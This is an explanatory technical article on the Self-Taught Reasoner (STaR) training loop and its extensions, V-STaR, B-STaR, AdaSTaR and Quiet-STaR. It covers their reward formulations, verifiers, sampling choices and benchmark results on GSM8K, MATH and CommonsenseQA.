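# Quiet-STaR, V-STaR and other extensions of the Self-Taught Reasoner

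## The STaR loop and what it leaves out

The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) trains a language model on solutions that the model itself has written. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, at Stanford University and Google Research, introduced it in *STaR* (2022). The model attempts a large set of questions, a program keeps the solutions that end in the right answer, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Several later methods extend this loop. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also uses the wrong solutions. B-STaR and *AdaSTaR* (2025) change which samples and questions are used for training. Quiet-STaR drops the questions and trains the model to generate short thoughts as it processes ordinary text.

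A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict each token from those before it (next-token prediction). Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of chosen texts, adjusting the model's weights so that it assigns those texts a higher probability.

A rationale is text that a model writes before an answer to improve that answer. The effect can be large. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on school mathematics. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

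Before STaR, researchers had two main ways to get a model to produce rationales. They could pay people to write thousands of them for fine-tuning, which is expensive and must be repeated for each kind of problem. Or they could put a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), which avoids that expense but is usually less accurate than fine-tuning a model on a large set of answers without rationales. STaR starts with a few worked examples and uses them to generate a large training set of rationales.

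Two benchmarks recur in this work. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper, holds about 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, which takes two steps: 4 × 24 = 96, then 96 / 16 = 6. CommonsenseQA is a test of everyday knowledge with 12,247 multiple-choice questions, which crowd-workers wrote around related concepts from a large concept graph (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, *CommonsenseQA*, 2018). One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the answer is a grocery cart. Each question has five options, so blind guessing scores 20%.

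### One round of the loop

1. Zelikman and colleagues start with a pretrained model, a set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. They place the examples in front of each question, and the model writes a rationale and an answer in the same style. At every position it takes its most probable token (greedy decoding), so each question yields one solution.
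2. A program compares the final answer with the known one and keeps the solution if they match. Nobody checks the rationale.
3. The model gets a second attempt at each failed question, this time with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. This is rationalization. If the new solution reaches the correct answer, it joins the training set without the hint, as though the model had found the rationale unaided.
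4. Fine-tuning on the collected solutions starts from the original pretrained model, not from the model of the previous round. The purpose is to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.
5. The fine-tuned model attempts the questions again, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 questions, then retries the other 60 with hints and gets 10 right. STaR then fine-tunes the model on those 50 solutions. The remaining 50 questions add nothing to that round's training, even though the dataset contains their answers. The improved model tries them again in the next round and may solve some. If it solves none, the training set hardly changes and the model stops improving. Without hints this happens sooner, because the model trains only on questions it could already answer.

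In an experiment with addition, the model without rationalization generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. With rationalization, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

The model in these experiments was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Its accuracy on the two benchmarks was as follows.

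| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The CommonsenseQA result attracted notice because GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. The hints hardly mattered on GSM8K, where they led to solutions for only 0.5% of the training questions, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. These scores are now of historical interest, since a recent model with 4 billion parameters can score above 80% on GSM8K before any self-training.

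### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Step 2 is a very simple form of reinforcement learning, although it looks like data cleaning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, gets a score for each (the reward), and is adjusted to score higher. Zelikman and colleagues noted the connection in 2022, and Davis and Recht's *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives a short derivation.

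Let p(z) be the probability that the model writes solution z, rationale and answer together, for a given question. Let R(z) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is then the model's chance of answering correctly:

J = Σ p(z) R(z)

Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The reward of a given text does not depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ R(z) ∇p(z). This sum runs over every possible text, which is far too many to compute. But calculus gives ∇p(z) = p(z) ∇log p(z), and substituting this yields

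∇J = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z)

The right-hand side is an average over solutions drawn from the model, so a modest number of samples can estimate it. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes sampled text more likely in proportion to its reward.

The term ∇log p(z) is the update that ordinary fine-tuning makes on the text z. A reward of 1 keeps this update, and a reward of 0 removes it. Fine-tuning on only the correct solutions therefore amounts to a policy gradient step, where the "policy" is the model that produces the samples.

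STaR only approximates this. It uses greedy decoding instead of random sampling, and it takes many training steps on one batch of solutions instead of drawing new ones after each step. The hinted solutions also come from a different distribution, because the model generates them with the answer in its prompt.

Davis and Recht show that if the update for a question averages over only its correct samples, training raises a quantity close to the logarithm of the probability of success. Going from 1% to 2% on one question then counts as much as going from 50% to 100% on another, whereas plain REINFORCE gives the second gain fifty times the weight. They find no strong reason to prefer the logarithm to the probability itself, and a model that always answers correctly maximizes both.

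If the model never gets a question right, every term is zero, so no choice of average helps. Zelikman and colleagues had this problem with the older and smaller GPT-2, which could not get the loop started even on arithmetic.

Two variants from 2023 draw many random samples per question and use no hints. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues' *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), runs a single round. It draws 100 samples per question from a model already fine-tuned on human solutions, then adds the distinct correct solutions to the human data. This raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9% to 41.7%. ReST-EM, from Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues' *Beyond Human Data* (2023), repeats the loop and restarts from the base model, as STaR does. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it draws 32 samples per problem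 and keeps at most 10 correct ones.

STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) use the same reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes RFT as weighting each sample 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Three limits

The loop needs questions with known answers, because both the check and the hint use the answer. Arithmetic, multiple-choice tests and programs with test cases meet this condition, but most written text does not. Zelikman and colleagues suggested treating the most common answer among many samples as the correct one, which would remove the need for known answers but still require questions.

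The loop also discards wrong solutions. On GSM8K, STaR's training set covered 28.7% of the questions, and the failed attempts at the rest went unused. REINFORCE can use wrong solutions by giving them a negative reward, which makes them less likely. But log p(z) has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering a wrong solution's probability until it damages the whole model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of STaR and related methods to leaving wrong solutions out.

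STaR is not always stable, however. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to determine whether a string of bits has even or odd parity. STaR worked in most settings but became unstable when they sampled with a lot of randomness and rewarded only the final answer. They attribute the instability to the combination of sparse rewards and a lack of negative rewards.

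The third limit is probably the hardest to remove. STaR checks only the final answer, so false positives (solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning) enter the training set. If each of the 100 questions has five options, a model that can reason its way through 25 and guesses on the other 75 will guess about 15 correctly. About 15 of its roughly 40 correct answers will therefore be lucky guesses.

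In one of the real cases Zelikman and colleagues report, the model answers a CommonsenseQA question about where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. Its rationale is that people wait for flights at an airport, but it then chooses the train station. This matches the dataset's answer, so the solution passes. The example came from a run in which the training data included some hints, and the model had learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of its rationale.

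Attempts to learn more from the hard questions tend to make this worse. Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM because it substantially increased false positives in their preliminary experiments, and *AdaSTaR* reports a 9% rise in them when sampling favours harder questions. Zelikman and colleagues found that more random sampling produced more lucky answers and worse models, yet RFT and ReST-EM both rely on it and improve accuracy. Stronger starting models may explain the difference. RFT, unlike STaR, also drops any solution whose calculations fail when a program reruns them.

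Two studies from 2026 examine how an answer-only filter affects a model over several rounds. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) study calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model is 70% confident in its answers, about 70% of them are correct. They argue that a model trained only on successes never learns to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning, and so becomes overconfident.

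They ran three rounds on MATH with six models of 1 to 8 billion weights from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families. After each solution they asked the model whether its answer was correct, and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 0.

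For Qwen-3-4B, STaR raised the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.273, a serious loss for a small gain in accuracy, from 40.7% to 43.2%. Yeom and colleagues describe the loss of calibration as consistent, but in the other five models the error changed by less than 0.025, and in three of those it fell. The three Llama models are weak evidence either way, because STaR barely changed their accuracy. When Yeom and colleagues tested the same Qwen-3-4B models on GSM8K, the error was lower after STaR (0.099) than before it (0.364). It seems that STaR training can cause overconfidence but does not always do so.

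Their remedy puts the wrong solutions back into training through a second task, in which the model labels its own solutions, right and wrong, with "yes" or "no". This cut the error on MATH to 0.137 for Qwen-3-4B at about the same accuracy as STaR, but raised it to 0.297 for the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B, compared with 0.124 under STaR.

The other study, Zhang's *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), addresses the false positives directly. It keeps a solution only if the final answer is right and the solution passes three further checks. A computer-algebra program recomputes the arithmetic in the steps. A second check looks for quantities that change value between distant steps without explanation, and a third enforces simple constraints, for example that a count of people is a non-negative whole number.

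Zhang ran five rounds on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, drawing eight solutions for each of the 7,473 training problems. In the first round, the answer check accepted 46,836 solutions, and the extra checks rejected 34% of those. Test accuracy started at 80.5%. With the full set of checks, it rose every round and reached 91.0%. With the answer check alone, it peaked at 86.6% in the third round and ended at 85.8%. With no filter, it fell to 73.2%. Zhang also tried majority voting, which keeps the solutions that agree with the most common answer, and accuracy ended at 85.1%. On these problems, using the true answers instead of a majority vote raised final accuracy by less than one percentage point, while also checking the steps raised it by about five more.

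These results come from one model and one training set. STaR restarts from the base model each round, but this design continues from the previous round's model. Errors can therefore accumulate that a restart might prevent, so the gap between the two filters could be smaller in a faithful STaR loop.

The checks also let through some faulty reasoning. A solution passes the arithmetic check if 80% of the expressions the program can read are correct. It passes automatically if the program can't read any, which was true of about a fifth of the right-answer solutions in the first round. A solution also passes if it uses the wrong operation but calculates correctly and still reaches the right number. CommonsenseQA rationales usually contain no arithmetic to recompute.

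## Using wrong answers and choosing training data: V-STaR, B-STaR and AdaSTaR

V-STaR uses the wrong solutions to train a second model that scores solutions. B-STaR adjusts how the model samples solutions and how strictly a filter selects them. AdaSTaR chooses which questions the model attempts.

### V-STaR

A verifier is a model that scores solutions, which makes it possible to pick the best of several. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained one on right and wrong solutions written by another model, the generator, which stayed fixed. V-STaR collects such solutions over several rounds. The generator improves each round, so its mistakes become harder to spot and make better training examples for the verifier.

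Hosseini and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written solutions. This is the first generator.
2. The generator writes 16 solutions to each training problem. A program labels each one right or wrong by its final answer or, for code, by running test cases.
3. The right solutions join the generator's training set. All 16 join the verifier's training set, with their labels.
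4. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on the enlarged set to get a new generator, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Three rounds produce 48 solutions per problem.
5. They train the verifier once, at the end, starting from the first generator.

V-STaR trains its verifier with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two texts relative to a fixed reference model. Each pair consists of a right solution, treated as the better text, and a wrong solution to the same problem. A problem with 6 right solutions and 10 wrong ones can supply 6 × 10 = 60 pairs. The human-written solutions also count as right, so even a problem that the generator never solves can supply pairs.

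For a problem x with a right solution y⁺ and a wrong solution y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r(y) = β log [V(y|x) / G(y|x)]

V(y|x) is the probability that the verifier assigns to solution y, and G(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, which is the first generator. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns the difference between the two values of r into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The verifier starts out identical to the reference, so both values of r are initially 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the right solution and halves that of the wrong one, the difference becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

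Training therefore scores the ratio of V(y|x) to G(y|x), but at test time V-STaR ranks solutions by V(y|x) alone. This avoids running the reference model, but it also makes the ranking depend on length and wording, because longer or unusually worded texts tend to have lower probabilities. Dividing by G(y|x) would cancel much of this effect.

The measure of success is Best-of-k, the chance that the verifier's top choice among k sampled solutions is correct. Drawing k solutions again and again gives a noisy estimate, so Hosseini and colleagues draw a larger number N once, rank them, and compute the average over every possible subset of size k:

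Best-of-k = Σ C(N−i−1, k−1) αᵢ / C(N, k), summed from i = 0 to N−k

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and αᵢ is 1 if the candidate at position i is right and 0 if it is wrong, with the top candidate at position 0. For example, if four candidates are ranked right, wrong, right, wrong and k is 2, there are six possible pairs, and the higher-ranked candidate is selected from each. The first candidate is selected from three pairs, the second from two and the third from one. The first and third are right, so a right candidate is selected from four of the six pairs and Best-of-2 is 2/3. Pass@1, the chance that one sampled solution is correct, is 1/2.

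The experiments used LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights, which much stronger models have since replaced. V-STaR improved on earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and by 4 to 12 points in code generation. However, the headline comparison with STaR favours V-STaR, because it compares V-STaR's Best-of-64 score, which allows 64 attempts at each problem, with STaR's Pass@1 score, which allows one. The test of transfer to MATH is also easier than it sounds. Its 150 problems all come from the dataset's lowest difficulty level and have numerical answers.

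The comparisons that give both sides the same number of attempts are more informative. On GSM8K, V-STaR clearly beat majority voting for up to 64 candidates, though the gap narrowed slightly beyond that. Three rounds of 16 samples also beat a single round of 48, so collecting data from improving generators helped. A fourth round on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, added only 0.3%.

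Hosseini and colleagues also trained Cobbe and colleagues' older type of verifier, which learns to classify solutions as right or wrong. On GSM8K it did not make good use of more than four candidates, and the DPO verifier did better. Both verifiers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

A DPO verifier is still a language model and can write solutions itself. Its ability to write them began to decline after a small number of training updates, while its ability to rank them improved greatly within 2,000 updates. V-STaR therefore needs two separate models, one to write solutions and one to rank them.

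### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

V-STaR's verifier outputs only a numerical score for each solution. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers that generate text. The simplest version answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. A stronger version first writes a rationale that checks the solution step by step, and averages the scores from 32 such rationales.

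Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated the training rationales in a process similar to the STaR loop. It judged each solution with a correct solution as a hint, and a program kept the rationales that reached the right verdict. Without the hint, the rationales kept were often poor, because a guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. The false-positive problem is therefore worse here than with five answer options.

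In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each before a 20% discount, and the solution gives $8 as the total for both. A verifier trained as a classifier scored this wrong solution 0.999 out of 1. The verifier that wrote out its reasoning identified the missing $10 and scored the solution 0.0015.

Both generative versions beat DPO verifiers built as in V-STaR. Hosseini, V-STaR's first author, was responsible for those DPO baselines, so careless implementation probably doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4% when the stronger version was used to select among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Much of a gain like this can come from using any verifier. On a test of college mathematics, accuracy was 47.6% with one solution per problem, 53.0% when the classifier was used to select among 32, and 56.1% when the generative verifier was used instead.

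*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that the score r(y) from DPO consistently ranks replies less accurately than a model with a dedicated scoring output, though its data were mainly about chat, summarization and following instructions. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. They trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, then paraphrased the replies. The model with a scoring output still ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO-style model ranked about 2% correctly.

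The weakness did not appear when Razin and colleagues moved from chat to mathematics or code, where the DPO-style models did as well as the others or better. They also showed that such a model can learn to check solutions without learning to produce them. In their experiment, the model had to recognize a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but could not write a single valid route. This fits Hosseini and colleagues' observation that their verifier became worse at generating solutions.

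Written verification takes a lot of computation, though. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a study that Hosseini co-led, counted the computation for both solving and checking. Its trained verifier wrote checks up to twice as long as a solution, so generating one solution and checking it 32 times could take as much computation as generating 65 solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the generative verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

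A scoring verifier that uses little compute can do better when combined with voting. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model to score solutions from a 32-billion-weight reasoning model. Scoring 32 solutions took about 2% as much compute as writing them. The table gives accuracy on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

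| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote of 32 | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Verifier's top choice of 32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by verifier scores | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

On both AIME tests, the verifier alone did worse than voting, whereas V-STaR's verifier beat voting on GSM8K. Hosseini and colleagues had also tried weighted voting and found no gain. The difference may be because V-STaR's verifier was as large as its generator, while the newer verifier is far smaller. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (November 2026) also combines scores with voting, and its variants matched or beat the other selection methods on all five benchmarks.

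V-STaR's main idea, training a verifier on both right and wrong solutions, has therefore lasted better than its use of DPO. Scoring verifiers are still useful when computation is limited, usually alongside voting. Written checks are worth the extra computation mainly on hard problems or when plenty of it is available. Longer checks also seem to work better. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking individual steps of difficult mathematics, more reasoning raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100. Taking several short judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain.

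### B-STaR

Self-training usually stops helping after three to five rounds. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, traced this to a loss of variety. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds, with 32 samples per problem, and measured the share of distinct equations in its correct solutions. When the filter checked only the final answer, this share fell sharply. Each round trains the model on the solutions it already tends to write, so the next round's samples are more alike and the model learns less from them.

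Accuracy on a single attempt can hide the problem. It was 17.0% after fine-tuning on human solutions and 23.0% after self-training with an answer check, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right fell from 60.8% to 57.2%. The self-trained model was more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve others even occasionally.

B-STaR responds by resetting two values each round: the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and the reward threshold a solution must exceed to enter the training set. In the mathematics experiments, the reward is 1 for a right answer, plus a rating from a process reward model, a verifier that rates each step. The lowest-rated step determines the overall rating. Because the reward is a sum, a wrong solution with highly rated steps can sometimes exceed the threshold.

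To choose the settings, Zeng and colleagues define a balance score for each problem:

b = min(n′/n\*, 1) × n′/n

Here n is the number of solutions selected, n′ is how many of those are right and distinct, and n\* is a target number. The first factor penalizes having too few right solutions, and the second penalizes selecting wrong ones. With a target of 6, selecting 2 solutions scores 1/3 if both are right and distinct. Selecting 64 scores 1/4 if 16 are right and distinct, and selecting 8 scores 3/4 if 6 are. Before each round, B-STaR tries different pairs of settings on 600 training problems and uses the pair with the highest average score on the full set.

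The temperature began at 0.5, when the model needed conservative sampling to produce any correct answers, and rose to 1.1 by the fifth round. The threshold changed only once, from 0 to −0.1 after the first round.

With Mistral-7B, B-STaR reached 53.8% on GSM8K and 27.8% on MATH, compared with 46.8% and 24.4% for the best competing methods. The chance of solving a MATH problem at least once in 32 attempts rose to 67.2%, so the extra variety was useful. With the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage shrank to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

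The threshold's contribution is less clear. Adjusting the temperature alone gave 53.1% on GSM8K, almost the full gain, but only 25.0% on MATH. Since the threshold hardly changed, a fixed value of −0.1 might have closed the gap on MATH. But B-STaR beat every fixed pair of settings that Zeng and colleagues tried, which supports adjusting at least the temperature.

### AdaSTaR

Even with varied samples, the loop trains mostly on easy questions, because those are the ones the model gets right. *AdaSTaR* measured this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Over ten rounds, easy questions entered training 10 to 13 times each and hard ones once or twice. Across six datasets, 72% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

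AdaSTaR keeps the questions in a queue, starting with those the model attempted longest ago. Among questions last attempted in the same round, those with the lowest success rate come first. AdaSTaR calculates this rate from samples it has already drawn, so it needs no extra sampling. It orders questions by when they were last attempted, not when they last entered training, because otherwise a weak model would keep returning to questions it could not solve. Each round ends once there are enough correct solutions for the next training step, so the model doesn't generate solutions that training would never use.

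Using the queue alone, which favours hard questions, raised false positives by 9% compared with ordinary sampling. GPT-4o judged 100 accepted solutions per method on each of four datasets, so the figure depends on that model's judgment. In one false positive, the question describes a block of 6 houses that receives 24 pieces of junk mail. The solution misreads this as 6 blocks, but still gets the right answer of 4 per house by dividing 24 by 6.

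A curriculum rule limits the effect. If the model attempts m questions in a round and its training accuracy is α, only the first mα² questions in the queue, rounded down, get updated records and move back. With 100 questions and 50% accuracy, the rule updates 25. The other 75 keep their old records and soon come up again. These tend to be easier because they were further down the queue, so a weak model repeats more easy questions. At 90% accuracy, the rule updates 81 and the repetition mostly disappears.

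AdaSTaR had the highest accuracy among the self-training methods on all six benchmarks, though it tied with three others at 77.0% on GSM8K. It used an average of 58.6% less training computation than the most accurate competitor. This reduction is better established than the gain in accuracy, since AdaSTaR's lead on the other five benchmarks was between 0.5 and 2 points and every result came from a single random seed. On GSM8K, it used 94% less computation than the most efficient of the three methods it tied with. On other datasets, some less accurate methods used less computation than AdaSTaR.

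Part of AdaSTaR's strength also comes from continuing to train the previous round's model instead of restarting from the base model. Across all the experiments, this change alone raised plain STaR's average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%.

Removing the curriculum rule cut AdaSTaR's average accuracy from 77.8% to 68.3%, but most of that drop came from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, where accuracy fell from 95.6% to 52.4%. On the other five datasets, the average fell from 74.2% to 71.5%, slightly below the 72.2% that the same loop reached with ordinary sampling. The queue therefore seems to help only when combined with the curriculum. The false-positive measurement did not include the full method, so it does not show how much the curriculum rule reduces false positives.

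The same experiments included B-STaR with an answer check and no process reward model. It scored below plain STaR on four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. This is a weak test of B-STaR, because every selected solution then has a right answer and the threshold has no effect. But the result suggests that B-STaR's gains in mathematics depend on the reward model.

The GSM8K results come from Qwen 2.5 3B because every STaR variant, including AdaSTaR, failed to improve Llama 3.2 3B on that benchmark. *AdaSTaR* attributes the failure to how difficult the task is for that base model. In mathematics, V-STaR and B-STaR reduce this risk by first fine-tuning on human-written solutions. This gives up part of STaR's original advantage, which was that it needed only about ten worked examples.

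## Quiet-STaR: a thought after every token

V-STaR, B-STaR and AdaSTaR need questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. The model generates a short thought after every token of an ordinary text, and the reward depends on how well it then predicts the tokens that follow. Those tokens take the place of a known answer, so almost any web page can be training data. Thoughts can help because much writing leaves reasoning unstated. A proof, for example, often skips steps between lines, and a model that works out the missing step should predict the next line better.

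The objective is to choose the model's weights so as to maximize

J = E[log p(rest | start, thought)]

Here "start" is the text up to some position, "rest" is the text after it, and E is the average over the training texts. The model writes the thought after seeing only the start.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that thoughts would not help an ideal language model, one that already gave every continuation its true probability. A thought is generated from the preceding text, so it adds no information about what follows. Real models fall short of this ideal, and a thought lets them break a difficult prediction into smaller steps.

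### Think: generating the thoughts in parallel

Generating thoughts separately for each position would be far too slow. Quiet-STaR can generate them together because one pass through a language model gives a prediction after every input token, not just the last.

Suppose a text consists of a start marker followed by "the", "cat" and "sat". One pass might predict "yes" after the marker, "orange" after "the", "saw" after "cat" and "down" after "sat". Each prediction is reasonable in its own place, but "yes orange saw down" is not a sentence that the model can continue, so each predicted word has to start a separate thought.

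An attention mask keeps these thoughts apart. Attention lets a model use other tokens when it processes a given one, and the mask specifies which tokens it can use.

| First word of the thought | Tokens it can use |
|---|---|
| "yes" | marker, itself |
| "orange" | marker, "the", itself |
| "saw" | marker, "the", "cat", itself |
| "down" | marker, "the", "cat", "sat", itself |

The next pass adds a second token to each of the four thoughts. Each new token can use the same text as the first token of its thought, plus the thought's earlier tokens. Twelve passes therefore produce a 12-token thought at every position. For the 256-token passages used in training, that is 3,072 thought tokens, or twice as many if the model samples two thoughts at each position.

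Two special tokens mark the start and end of each thought. Both start with the model's internal representation of a dash, which writers often use for a pause, and training then adjusts that representation for each token. Zelikman and colleagues multiply the gradients for these two tokens by 100 so that they adapt quickly. Every thought in a given run has the same length, so the model does not decide when to stop thinking, and a thought can end in the middle of a phrase.

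### Talk: mixing two predictions

A pretrained model is not used to thoughts interrupting a text, so at first they make its predictions worse. Quiet-STaR therefore makes two predictions, one with the thought and one without it. A small added network, the mixing head, sets the weight w that combines them:

log p = w log p(without thought) + (1 − w) log p(with thought)

Suppose the true continuation has a probability of 0.1 without a thought and 0.4 with a helpful one. If w is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.2. An unhelpful thought that lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.025 gives a combined probability of 0.05. (These figures ignore a final rescaling that makes the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1.)

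When Zelikman and colleagues removed the mixing head and used only the prediction made after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts and did not improve on any benchmark. But the mixing head also makes training less stable, because the value of a thought depends on a weight, w, that changes during training. If w is 1, even a thought that allows a perfect prediction earns no reward. They also tried giving the model separate output layers for thinking and for predicting, but each time training was too unstable for the model to learn.

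### Learn: rewarding useful thoughts

A good thought may capture the meaning of what comes next without helping to predict the exact next word, so the reward covers several future tokens. The training program supplies the true tokens after the thought and records the probability the model gives each one, based on the true tokens before it (teacher forcing). The product of these probabilities is the model's probability for the true continuation.

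The model samples at least two thoughts at each position, and the reward for each one is

r = log p − log p̄

where p is the probability of the true continuation with that thought, and p̄ is the average of p over all the thoughts sampled there. The two thoughts in the example above give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, so the average is 0.125. Their rewards are log(0.2/0.125), about +0.47, and log(0.05/0.125), about −0.92.

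*Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the second term as the average of the logarithms, which would make the rewards +0.69 and −0.69. The formula as printed uses the logarithm of the average, which is never lower than the average of the logarithms. The printed formula is therefore stricter, and with three or more thoughts, fewer of them may earn a positive reward.

The REINFORCE update then changes the weights in the direction

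r ∇log p(thought | start), if r > 0

The first thought becomes more likely, in proportion to its reward of 0.47. The second has no effect, because Quiet-STaR drops negative rewards. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made training more stable, though they note it may introduce some bias. STaR also trains only on successes, but Quiet-STaR measures success relative to the other thoughts at the same position. If every thought there makes the prediction worse than having no thought, the least harmful one can still earn a positive reward.

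Quiet-STaR uses a second loss, −log p for the true continuation, alongside the REINFORCE update. This loss trains the mixing head and also continues to train the underlying model on ordinary next-token prediction.

### Results

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on OpenWebMath, a collection of mostly technical web pages. They tested the model on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA without fine-tuning it on either benchmark or putting worked examples in the prompt. Its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on C4, a more varied collection of web text, gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The researchers had expected technical pages to contain more tokens that benefit from reasoning.

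The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer without writing out a solution. It could reason only in its short thoughts, which are rarely long enough for a problem with several steps. The same kind of model scores around 40% on GSM8K when it writes out several solutions and the most common answer is used.

The scoring is also unusual because it measures the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the candidate answers. Suppose a model gives the five options of a CommonsenseQA question probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first option is correct. Under Huang and colleagues' formula for this method, the score is 0.20/0.50, or 40%, although the model's top choice is right. The average score can therefore rise because the model gives more probability to correct answers it already ranked first. The 10.9-point gain on CommonsenseQA does not necessarily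 mean that the model got an additional 10.9% of the questions right, and the scores are not comparable with STaR's 72.5%.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B and got results close to the original ones. They also extended it to Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5, GSM8K | Qwen2.5, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no thoughts | 4.9% | 35.4% | 11.6% | 52.4% |
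| 8-token thoughts, 4 future tokens | 7.2% | 39.3% | 11.9% | 54.9% |
| 12-token thoughts, 4 future tokens | 8.4% | 43.4% | 17.1% | 59.7% |
| 16-token thoughts, 8 future tokens | 9.8% | 45.3% | 17.7% | 66.5% |

Longer thoughts gave higher scores in both studies. The fairest comparison in the table is between thoughts of 8 and 12 tokens, because the reward covers four future tokens for both. The 16-token runs also changed the number of future tokens, so thought length may not explain all of their advantage.

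Zelikman and colleagues tested the other design choices with 12-token thoughts. Rewarding a thought for improving on the prediction made without one worked well, but comparing several thoughts with each other added about 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3 points on CommonsenseQA. Using three or four thoughts per position instead of two added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Predicting more than one future token added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA. Predicting more than two did not improve accuracy further, although the thoughts seemed more coherent.

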